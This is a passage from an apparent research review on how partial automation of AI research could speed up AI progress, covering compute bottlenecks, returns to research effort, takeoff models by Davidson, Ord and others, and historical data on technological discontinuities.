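| 50% | 2 | 5.5 | 101 |
| 80% | 5 | 33 | 101 |
| 90% | 10 | 68 | 101 |
| 95% | 20 | 91 | 101 |
| 99% | 100 | 101 | 101 |

The less one task can replace another, the later the speed-up comes. With perfect substitution, the company gets the whole gain as soon as AI can do anything useful, because the company can do more of the tasks AI can do and less of everything else. With a fixed recipe, about nine tenths of the gain comes after AI has reached a 90% share. Until then, most of the AI workforce has nothing useful to do, because the work people still do limits the pace. In the middle column, most of the gain comes between 50% and 90%.

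Nobody has measured σ for the tasks of AI research. Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61 comes from Epoch AI's model of the whole economy, and he allows values from 0 to 0.83. If AI did half the tasks and there were no limit on the number of AI workers, research could go at most 2 times as fast with σ at 0, about 6 times as fast at 0.61 and about 59 times as fast at 0.83.

The choice of σ can also change the speedup inferred from company data. Kwa estimated Anthropic's speedup as the square root of an eightfold rise in code, or about 2.8, which matches the formula for σ = 1 when coding takes half of a researcher's time. Amdahl's law, which assumes that research needs each kind of work in fixed proportions, gives 1.8 for the same data. Neither figure is obviously right. Fixed proportions are probably too strict an assumption, since researchers do change their methods when one kind of work gets faster.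 But they can't replace all judgement with code, and more code also means more results to interpret.

### From labour to progress

Adding research labour speeds up AI progress less than proportionally, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and a larger workforce duplicates more of its work. One AI researcher whom Forethought interviewed pointed out that engineers also create work for each other, such as code review, and that adding more of them can even slow a project down.

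It therefore matters whether AI provides more workers or faster ones. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* applies a strong penalty for working in parallel, so that 50 times as many workers get only about as much done as the original staff working 5 times faster (50^0.4 is about 4.8). Workers who thought 50 times faster would avoid this penalty, but they would still have to wait for their experiments.

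Raising the labour speed-up to a power below 1 is a simple way to allow for these losses. The two exponents are illustrative, and the results apply to progress in software.

| Share that AI does | Labour speed-up | Progress speed-up, exponent 0.3 | Progress speed-up, exponent 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 5 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
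| 95% | 20 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| 99% | 100 | 4.0 | 16 |

A company could therefore automate half of its research and speed up software progress by only 20% to 50%. Overall AI progress would speed up by less, because some of it comes from buying more chips. Under Greenblatt's split between software and chips, if software improves four times as fast, AI as a whole improves 2.2 times as fast.

A company's budget gives a rough idea of the exponent. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use the standard result that a firm spending its money well gets as much progress from the last dollar it pays researchers as from the last dollar it spends on chips. If salaries are a third of such a firm's budget, 1% more labour raises research output by about a third of 1%. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of training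 a model, which suggests an exponent close to 0.3.

A guess about the effect of more compute gives the same exponent for labour. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher from Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who thought the programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". Five is roughly 10 to the power 0.7, so the exponent for compute would be about 0.7. If ten times as much compute and labour together made research ten times faster, the exponent for labour would be about 0.3.

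Neither figure is much use for predicting the effect of very large changes. A budget share shows what a little more labour would add at today's prices, and the figure for chips is one researcher's guess. AI workers also run on chips that the company could have used for experiments. With exponents of 0.3 for labour and 0.7 for chips, a company that gives a fifth of its experiment chips to AI workers slows its progress by about 14%. A tenfold labour speed-up then makes progress 1.7 times as fast instead of twice as fast.

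### The dispute over computing power

If labour and computing power are poor substitutes, there is a limit to how much extra labour can speed up progress. Each addition of labour brings less than the last, until more researchers make no difference. Experiments need chips to run on, so once every experiment is as well designed as it can be, even a million more researchers couldn't speed up the work. A constant exponent leaves out this limit, because it implies that enough extra labour could speed up progress by any amount.

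Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for AI research, so it based this argument on US manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is estimated at about 0.7. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that, if labour and computing power had equal weight, this elasticity would limit software progress to about 6 times today's pace, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. Forethought's own best guess, converted to an elasticity, is between about 0.83 and 1. That puts the limit at 32 times today's pace or higher, with no limit if the elasticity is 1.

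The same formula also gives the speed-up for smaller increases in labour, with computing power held fixed.

| Elasticity between labour and computing power | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 (close to Epoch AI's figure) | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 (low end of Forethought's guess) | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
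| 1 (high end of Forethought's guess) | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

With ten times the labour, research goes 2.4 times as fast by Epoch AI's figure and 2.8 to 3.2 times as fast by Forethought's range. The two estimates therefore differ very little for a company that has automated most of its research but still depends on people. They differ a lot after full automation, when labour grows a thousandfold.

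Forethought expects a higher elasticity than in manufacturing for several reasons. The manufacturing estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, so applying them to a thousandfold change is a huge extrapolation. They also cover only the effect of adding more workers, while AI researchers may be smarter as well as more numerous. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms find new ways to use the input that has become plentiful, and Forethought thinks fast AI workers could reorganise research in days or weeks.

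Forethought's most interesting argument is that the scarce input is experiments rather than computing power itself. When better algorithms halve the computing power that an experiment requires, the same chips can run twice as many. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and that better algorithms don't make room for more of these in the same way, because the largest models use all the computing power a company can give them. Forethought replies that training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips over the past ten years, so the world can run far fewer of these experiments, yet algorithms have kept improving. That is good evidence against the idea that near-frontier experiments strictly limit progress, but weaker evidence against a partial limit, because the number of researchers grew quickly in the same years and may have made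 up for the loss.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argues that if an AI company with fewer researchers and less time, but the same total computing power, would make much less progress, then a company with many fast automated researchers should make much more. The comparison is useful, but the two effects are not symmetrical. In the formula with an elasticity of 0.71, cutting labour to a tenth makes progress about four times slower, while multiplying it by ten makes progress only 2.4 times faster. It is therefore consistent to expect a large loss from removing most of the researchers but only a modest gain from adding many more.

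Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research. They collected estimates of staff, wages, chip prices and computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, so how far companies shifted towards chips indicates how well the two substitute for each other. Their first model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean no ceiling. Their second model measures experiments relative to the size of the largest training runs and gives an elasticity of about zero, which would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

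This contradiction is less informative than it looks. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company and year, and no separate figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different ratio for OpenAI in 2024, when it used about 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. A different ratio wouldn't by itself overturn the results, but the gap shows how uncertain one of the main inputs is.

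A shortage of chips may also be hard to get around by experimenting on small models. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that most past algorithmic improvements helped large models much more than small ones. If algorithmic improvements generally work this way, automated researchers would soon need larger training runs to benefit from their discoveries. But researchers may have found improvements for large models because they were building large models, and could look for other kinds if chips were short. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on computing power mixed. They add that some extrapolation from very small experiments already works and that more research could improve it.

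Forethought gives a very speculative range of 2 to 20 times for the initial speed-up from automating software work, which matches the interviews in its *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In March 2024, five current or former researchers at leading AI companies imagined that their employer had 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which amounts to 900 times the labour. The copies would run on extra chips, and the company's computing power would keep growing at its usual rate.

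Most of the five said the main obstacle was the time and computing power that experiments take. One thought three years of ordinary progress would still take two years. Another thought 60 years of progress would take three. A third expected the first three years' worth to come ten times faster, but ten years' worth to come only about three times faster. If 900 times the labour makes progress 2 to 20 times faster, the exponent is between 0.10 and 0.44, so even the highest estimate is below the 0.6 in the table. The sample is tiny and came from the interviewers' own contacts, who probably expected faster progress than most researchers did. The interviewees were also asked about copies of existing staff, so their answers leave out any gain from AI that is better at research than those staff.

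### What the other 10% consists of

When AI does 90% of a company's research, the speed-up depends heavily on whether people still work on part of every project. If they do, the labour speed-up is at most tenfold, and with the illustrative exponents software improves two to four times as fast. If people instead keep a tenth of the projects and AI does the rest alone, only that tenth has to wait for them.

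Some of the remaining work may also be unnecessary. If half of the last 10% is internal reports and meetings that the company could do without, dropping them leaves 5% and raises the labour speed-up from 10 times to 20 times. Other tasks are harder to avoid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions bottlenecks that tests of AI research skills leave out, such as ambiguous goals and the long time it takes to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model.

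A task can hold up research even if it takes little time. Suppose an experiment runs for 8 hours and finishes in the evening. A researcher looks at the results 16 hours later and needs ten minutes to choose the next experiment. Her decision is a very small part of the human work, but waiting for it takes up two thirds of each day. If AI made the decision at once, this series of experiments would go three times as fast. The company as a whole would gain less if other teams had been using the chips overnight.

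AI might also speed up only some kinds of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs on the chips. If it already reaches 50% of the maximum physically possible efficiency, AI programmers can at most double it, however many there are. And if a training run has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of computing power, cutting one part's use to a tenth reduces the total by only 45%. If AI speeds up only improvements like these, it could do 90% of a company's research hours and make rapid progress on things that soon stop mattering.

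Choosing experiments may be the most valuable part of the last 10%, because good choices get more out of the same chips. Forethought's interviewees disagreed widely about how much there is to gain. One doubted that near-optimal choices would be much better than those of competent researchers today. Another thought that dividing people and chips better between projects could make a project 10 to 100 times faster, while a third put that gain at 5%. If the gain is small, a company that has automated everything else loses little by leaving these choices to people, as long as they decide quickly. But if the gain is anywhere near the high estimate, that company is still missing most of the possible speed-up.

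## Models that run from partial to full automation

A speed-up formula calculates the pace of research for a given automation share. In a dynamic model, the share rises as AI improves, and the higher share makes AI improve faster. The length of the transition then depends on two separate guesses: how much each share speeds up research, and how much AI has to improve to get from one share to the next.

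In an invented example, effective compute has to grow 10,000-fold for AI to go from automating 20% of research tasks to automating all of them. Each tenfold step adds 20 percentage points and would take people two years without AI. The AI available at the start of each step speeds up that whole step by a factor of the labour speed-up, 1/(1 − f), raised to one of the two illustrative exponents used earlier.

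| Share at the start of the step | No help from AI | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24 months | 22 months | 21 months |
| 40% | 24 months | 21 months | 18 months |
| 60% | 24 months | 18 months | 14 months |
| 80% | 24 months | 15 months | 9 months |
| **Whole transition** | **96 months** | **76 months** | **62 months** |

This example has no jumps, even with the larger exponent, where the company takes almost two years to go from 20% to 40% and nine months to go from 80% to 100%.

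### Davidson's model of 2023

Davidson built his 2023 model for Open Philanthropy around this loop. He assumes that, with 2020 algorithms, some amount of computing power would have been enough to train an AI that could do all cognitive tasks, and that better algorithms only reduce that amount. The key quantity is the effective compute of the largest training run, which is the product of algorithm quality, computing power per dollar, and the dollars a developer spends on the run.

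Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. He interpolates for the shares in between, so the gradual rise in automation is an assumption of his model rather than a result.

The evidence on the size of the gap is thin and mixed. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. If chimpanzees couldn't do even 20% of human tasks, a model three times as large might cross the whole gap. Training it would take about ten times as much compute, since a larger model also needs more data. But AI is much better at some tasks than others, which could make the gap wider. Davidson points out that language models seem likely to solve some benchmarks with about 10,000 times less training compute than others, and he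 expects real tasks to vary more than benchmarks do. He also notes that the chimpanzee comparison is weak because it treats intelligence as a single scale, which leaves out this unevenness.

In Davidson's model, effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first if AI doesn't help. Growth falls to about 2.5-fold a year once developers can no longer raise the share of the world's AI chips used for their largest training run. At an average of roughly threefold a year, crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes eight years. Davidson describes this as the transition that would happen if people used their AI only for demonstrations.

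The full model replaces these fixed rates with three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, each function combines capital, human labour, effective compute and a level of automation, and the functions' outputs determine the capital, computing power and automation of the next time step. In this loop, a developer trains a larger model that can do a few more of the tasks. Copies of it automate those tasks in software research, chip research and the rest of the economy. Algorithms then improve sooner, chips get cheaper, and higher output leaves more money for the next training run.

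Davidson's best-guess transition lengthens from 8 years to 12 when he models human investment more carefully and adds extra bottlenecks. It shortens to 5 when he also includes the work AI does. When he varies all the uncertain inputs together in many simulations, the median falls to about 3 years, for two reasons. First, if full automation needs little computing power, the gap between partial and full automation can't be very wide, which removes many of the slowest cases. Second, AI may automate research more easily than other work, in which case research is already moving faster when the transition begins.

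All these figures are for tasks in the whole economy. The summary of Davidson's report gives a median of 2.9 years and the *Description* gives 3.6, so the decimals are unreliable. For research on software and hardware, the median was 4.3 years, but a tenth of the simulations took less than 1.6 years and another tenth took more than 14.6.

### The odds he gave

Davidson then adjusted the results using his own judgment, because the model leaves out delays in training and using AI, as well as some kinds of sudden progress. In 2023, he gave these odds that the transition from 20% to 100% would take less than a given time, assuming that AI reaches 100% this century.

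| Transition shorter than | AI research | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about 10% | about 25% |
| 3 years | about 30% | about 50% |
| 10 years | about 70% | about 80% |

Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before the wider economy, but the transition takes longer for research because it starts earlier. For example, if AI could do 20% of AI research in year 0, 20% of the economy's tasks in year 3, and all of both in year 5, the transition would take five years for research and two for the economy. Davidson expected that by the time AI could do 20% of the economy's tasks, it would have automated between 20% and 40% of AI research, speeding up that research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8.

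The odds also depend heavily on how much computing power full automation needs. Davidson's median was 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. With a median of 10^31, his odds for the whole economy rise to about 40% for under one year, 70% for under three and 90% for under ten. A lower requirement narrows the gap between partial and full automation. Developers would also reach that gap while their largest runs still used a small fraction of the world's chips, so they could cross much of it just by spending more.

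Both columns are forecasts from 2023, when AI did very little AI research. Davidson called his probabilities unstable, but the relative likelihoods are still useful. He saw a real chance that the transition would take less than a year, even without a sudden breakthrough, though for AI research he thought it was about three times as likely to take more than ten years. On his account, a transition that long requires full automation to be very hard to reach, because AI progress was already fast in 2023 and would probably speed up.

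### When a partly automated loop accelerates by itself

Growing investment and chip production help drive the feedback loop in Davidson's model. A stricter test is whether AI progress would still accelerate if the number of researchers and chips stayed fixed. Under full automation, that depends on whether the returns to research effort, r, are above 1. A similar condition applies to partial automation.

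Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from growth economics. If A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour, then

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

up to a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β. With full automation, E is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

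Now let people do part of the work. If L is the human staff and f the automation share, a simple way to combine them is

E = L^(1−f) × A^f

With L fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λf − β), so it increases as A rises if λf > β, or equivalently if **f × r > 1**. At full automation, f = 1 and this becomes the familiar condition r > 1.

Chan and colleagues quote estimates of r by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The middle row below uses the averages of their exponents, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01.

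| Returns to research effort (r) | Share at which the loop accelerates by itself |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | never, short of outside help |
| 1.2 | above about 83% |
| 1.39 | above about 72% |
| 1.9 | above about 53% |

With the average exponents, each doubling of software quality takes 24% longer than the one before when half of research is automated. At 72% automation, every doubling takes the same time. At 90%, each takes 16% less time than the one before, and at 100%, 24% less.

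These thresholds illustrate how the condition works and are not forecasts. Chan and colleagues apply r only to full automation. Uncertainty in r alone also makes the thresholds very imprecise: the 90% intervals for r in the three subfields are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. The first two intervals include values at which even full automation wouldn't make the loop accelerate.

### How good the estimates of r are

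Estimates of r compare how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. If software improved faster than effort grew, r is probably above 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collect such estimates in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The median for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates in other areas are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI learns from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson adjust upward for gains that these measures miss, such as better use of a model after its initial training, and estimate that r is between 1 and 4.

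They then cut this to between 0.5 and 2 because all the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly. The historical r may therefore reflect the combined effect of researchers' work and new chips, whereas a software feedback loop would run without new chips.

Other problems could move estimates of r up or down. Chan and colleagues point out that Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each field, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields. Existing estimates also use the efficiency of training, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends more directly on the efficiency of running them. More capable AI might be worth more than a larger number of mediocre copies, which would raise r.

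The average λ of 1.40 is a reason for caution. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress, whereas most economists assume that researchers duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. An error in λ would affect the predicted speed of progress even if r is right. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, with the first doubling taking 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster within about 17 months. If λ and β were both half as large, r and all the thresholds above would stay the same, but a tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months.

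Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions the usual inference from historical growth rates to an explosion, because only so much research can be done in parallel. Economists have tested these equations mostly on growth of a few percent a year, in fields where the workforce grew slowly. An AI workforce that doubles every few months would be far outside that range.

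### When people hold up the rest

The formula L^(1−f) × A^f gives a high estimate of how much partial automation speeds up research, because it assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between the tasks AI does and the tasks people do. AI can then make up for missing human work without limit, so even when f is 10%, enough AI could make research arbitrarily fast. If the elasticity is lower, the threshold for f is no longer a fixed number.

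With an elasticity of 0.61 and an automation share of 90%, the formula implies that 1% more AI workers raise research output by 0.89% when the AI workforce is ten times the size of the human staff. This is almost exactly what the simple formula gives. The gain falls to 0.66% at 100 times the staff and 0.31% at 1,000 times. With r at 1.39, the loop accelerates by itself only while the gain is above 0.72%. It would therefore accelerate at first and later stop accelerating by itself, even though the automation share stayed at 90%. With a fixed recipe, more AI workers would add nothing once there were enough to do AI's 90% quickly.

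With strict bottlenecks, automating less than 100% of AI research can't keep the feedback loop accelerating forever. This assumes the automated share stays fixed, but in practice it rises as AI improves.

Under the generous formula, a company whose AI workforce is 100 times its staff and does half of the research has ten times the research input its staff would manage alone (the square root of 100). Suppose AI then doubles in quality. If the share of research done by AI, f, stays at 50%, the input rises to 14 times, which doesn't keep up with the growing difficulty of research, so the next doubling takes 24% longer. If f has risen to 55%, the input is 18 times and the next doubling takes 14% less time, so progress accelerates even though f is far below the threshold of 72%.

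Raising the automated share of research helps even when bottlenecks are strict. If research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, each halving of the human share doubles the maximum speed of research. An observer who saw research speeding up at 55% automation couldn't tell from that alone whether the feedback loop had become self-sustaining. If automation then stalled, the acceleration would continue only if the automated share was above the threshold and bottlenecks were weak. Otherwise it would fade.

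### Models that begin near the end

Eth and Davidson's model starts when AI can do every research task, and it holds the number of chips constant. It doesn't cover the period before full automation, but they expect AI that can do most research tasks to come first and to speed up software progress considerably, since people could spend their time on whatever AI still couldn't do. They cite some early signs of this, such as researchers who said a coding assistant had roughly doubled their productivity while programming.

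By then, Eth and Davidson guess, partial and full automation together would have cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two. What happens afterwards depends on r. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. Progress is still fast in this case, even though it is slowing. Eth and Davidson think 30-fold in a year might be similar to the recent growth in AI capacity from software, chips and spending combined, and it would come from AI already good enough to replace its developers. With r at 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

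They also describe how a sudden gain in ability could lead to a short period of partial automation before full automation. The first AI to match human researchers at everything might need thousands of seconds of computation to do what an expert does in one second, so ten million copies would do only as much as a few thousand people. In Davidson's terms, AI could perform all the tasks but not yet automate them, and the company would keep its staff until efficiency improved. A tenfold improvement would take 20 months if efficiency doubled every six months, and a little over three months if it doubled every month.

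Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 takeoff forecast, written to accompany AI 2027, begins slightly earlier, with a superhuman coder. This is an AI that does all of an AI company's coding better and more cheaply than the company's best engineers but doesn't yet replace the people who decide what to try. Three more milestones follow, each with a multiplier for how much faster software progress goes than it would with people alone.

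| Milestone | Multiplier | Time for a year of ordinary software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 10 weeks |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 2 weeks |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | a day and a half |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | under five hours |

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people without AI would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divide by the speed-up from AI. If people would need four years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher, and the speed-up rises steadily from 5 to 25 times, the step takes about five months. This is the only step in the table that leads from partial to full automation. The short calendar times follow from two assumptions, the order of automation (coding first, judgement later) and the size of the speed-ups. If a superhuman coder only doubled the pace of software progress,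 because experiments still had to wait for chips, the same method would give a much longer step.

Its successor, the AI Futures Model (Lifland, Halstead, Kastner and Kokotajlo, 2026), calculates the speed-up instead of assigning one to each milestone. It separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments a company runs, and taste determines how valuable each one is. Both abilities improve as effective compute grows, and better research makes effective compute grow faster. This is closer to Davidson's approach than the 2025 forecast was, and it has the advantage of allowing for a company that has automated nearly all of its coding but is still limited by computing power. But the path of automation still comes from assumptions about how quickly each skill improves with effective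 compute, and taste is harder to measure than coding.

### Feedback through chips and money

A loop that is too weak to accelerate progress by itself may do so in combination with others. Better AI can help design chips, better chips allow more AI, and a richer economy pays for more research on both. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each loop alone would be enough to sustain accelerating progress: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The loops that are more likely to sustain acceleration are also slower, because they involve factories.

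In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors as a network. Progress in one sector helps the others, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas.

For example, suppose a 10% improvement in software leads, through better AI researchers, to a further 8% improvement in software. On its own, this loop would die out because each round is smaller than the last. Now suppose the same 10% also leads to 3% better chips, which bring another 2.4% improvement in software. The chip loop would also die out on its own, but together the two loops improve software by 10.4%, slightly more than the original 10%, so the improvements grow.

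In one simulation calibrated to recent AI trends, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. No real economy will grow infinitely fast, but the result suggests that very fast growth might be possible without robots or AI that can do everything. Because the simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, it provides no evidence about how that automation happens.

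They find that bottlenecks, the tasks AI can't do, don't overturn the result if automation advances fast enough. This fits the case of a fixed recipe, where the ceiling on research keeps rising as long as people's share of the work keeps shrinking. Each halving of that share doubles the ceiling, whether from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%. The condition is demanding because explosive growth needs the halvings to come faster and faster, while the last few percent may well be the hardest tasks to automate. Chan and colleagues call this evidence indirect and note that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold back the rest. The disagreement over bottlenecks therefore becomes a disagreement about how long the last tasks will take to automate, which a model of the transition would ideally predict.

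### How long each round takes

Most of these models treat improvement as continuous, as if each small gain immediately helped produce the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) works out what changes when each round of improvement takes time. He calls the length of a round the generation time.

Eth and Davidson give a simple example of an explosion in which the first doubling takes two months and each later one takes 75% as long as the one before. The doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.1 and 0.8 months and so on, so infinitely many fit into eight months. If each doubling needs one round of the loop and no round can take less than a month, the first three doublings still take about 4.6 months, but the rest take a month each. Progress is then extremely fast but no longer accelerating, and by the end of month eight there have been six doublings, a 64-fold improvement.

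Ord proves more generally that growth can head to infinity at a finite date only if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough, however much each round achieves. He thinks it very unlikely that they could shrink that far. Some rounds are already short (an AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds), but such changes affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research and would soon run out. Training a new model takes months. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, they could cut training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. Ord accepts that this would speed things up but expects there to be a limit to how short training can get.

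If each round improves AI by a constant factor, he expects the path to have several phases:

- While people do the research, AI improves at a steady percentage rate.
- As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter, and the rate itself rises.
- With research fully automated and rounds near their minimum length, AI improves at a steady rate again, far higher than before.
- Eventually improvements run out and progress levels off.

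Under the f × r condition, the loop starts to accelerate by itself once AI does most of the research, and it accelerates most strongly when AI does all of it. In Ord's phases, the pace instead rises during partial automation, as slow human work drops out of each round, and stops rising at about the time the last human work disappears. Unlike the f × r condition, Ord's phases assume that the gain per round is constant. If better AI researchers also achieve more per round, progress can keep accelerating after full automation, though still without reaching infinity at a fixed date.

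Ord assumes that rounds get shorter as AI does more of the research, but he doesn't say which tasks AI takes over first, and the order could matter a great deal. If a round has three months of training and three months of human work, automating all the human work only doubles the number of rounds per year. Testing his account would require data on how long rounds take in practice, which he suggests governments might make AI companies report.

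They would learn less from measurements of speed. Ord points out that growth rates rising by a constant amount each month never lead to an explosion towards infinity, though many people would think one had started if an AI measure grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. He argues that without strong assumptions about the equation, data from a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, and this applies equally to an estimate of r. He doesn't find that reassuring, because if automation made AI progress ten times faster and it never accelerated again, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

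## What earlier automation and earlier technologies show

Most models of the transition assume that automation rises smoothly, so they can't show how likely a jump is. The history of technology gives a rough base rate for jumps. The *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) by AI Impacts, a research group on the future of AI, covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

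### How often technologies jump

The group measured the size of each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity had been rising by 2 units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years. At the earlier rate, that rise would have taken 100 years instead of 5, so the jump is 95 years. The group counted jumps of more than 100 years as large. Sparse or irregular records produce apparent jumps by chance, so a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly broke an established trend.

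Of the 38 trends, 20 had jumps of at least ten years' progress, and 12 had large, clear ones. The large, clear jumps supplied about 14% of the progress in an average trend. These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked specifically for cases of sudden progress. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group started from about ninety suggestions, some of which it had offered a reward for, and found others by searching for pictures of abrupt graphs.

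*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) attributes all the large, clear jumps in progress to ten events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a ceramic superconductor. None of them is a case of machines taking over a whole line of work.

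Trends in a single feature of a product, such as size or speed, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. A jump in one feature may not make a product more useful. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but lost money for years. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but it isn't clear that they were cheaper for the same explosive power. The automation share depends on whether AI does the whole of a task well enough, so it is more like the broader measures, which jumped less often, than like a ship's weight.

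The first non-stop transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes flew faster and further each year, but this didn't affect the speed record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When Alcock and Brown made the flight in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the fastest liner. The share of AI research that is automated could jump similarly if AI had to reach a certain reliability before companies let it run projects alone. But anyone who had plotted the range of aeroplanes could have predicted that the record would fall, and tests of AI on increasingly long research tasks could give similar warning.

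AI Impacts' definition is also very hard to meet in a field that moves as fast as AI. In Davidson's model, the gap between 20% and full automation equals about eight years of progress without help from AI. If a single new model crossed that gap overnight, the jump would still be too small for AI Impacts to count even as moderate. The rarity of hundred-year jumps is therefore weak evidence against a jump in AI research. The same problem affects the two AI trends in the collection, chess ratings and image recognition, neither of which jumped by ten years. For image recognition, the group had only two years of earlier results to compare with.

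Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress, which may be a more useful finding. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden gain in AI research ability would be a reason to expect further fast progress rather than a return to the old trend.

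### From beginner to champion

AI Impacts also measured how long AI took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best humans. If this took little time, sudden automation would be more likely, since AI would go from useless to better than everyone before people had time to adapt.

| Task | Human range that AI crossed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | about 50 years |
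| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | about 38 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a computer strategy game | Beginner to high professional | about 21 years |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |

The summary figure for chess comes from AI Impacts. The draughts figure, which could be as low as 33 years, comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), Go programs reached beginner level before 1987 and superhuman level in 2017. AlphaGo's break with the trend, which Yudkowsky relies on, therefore came at the end of decades of progress through the human range.

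Recognizing photographs is the exception. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), computers took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person, and only three more to match a trained one. AI research may be closer to this case than to chess. The least experienced person at an AI company is already a skilled programmer, so the range from the newest engineer to the best researcher covers only the upper part of the range from novice to expert. The early chess programmers also had tiny budgets and slow computers compared with today's AI companies, and their programs would surely have crossed the human range sooner with more effort behind them.

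But each of these times is for a single task, and AI research involves many. Suppose AI takes three years to cross the human range on each research task, and enters that range on the easiest task five years before the hardest. The whole transition then takes eight years. As Christiano argued, AI can also do useful work well before it matches the best people.

### Seventy years of automation

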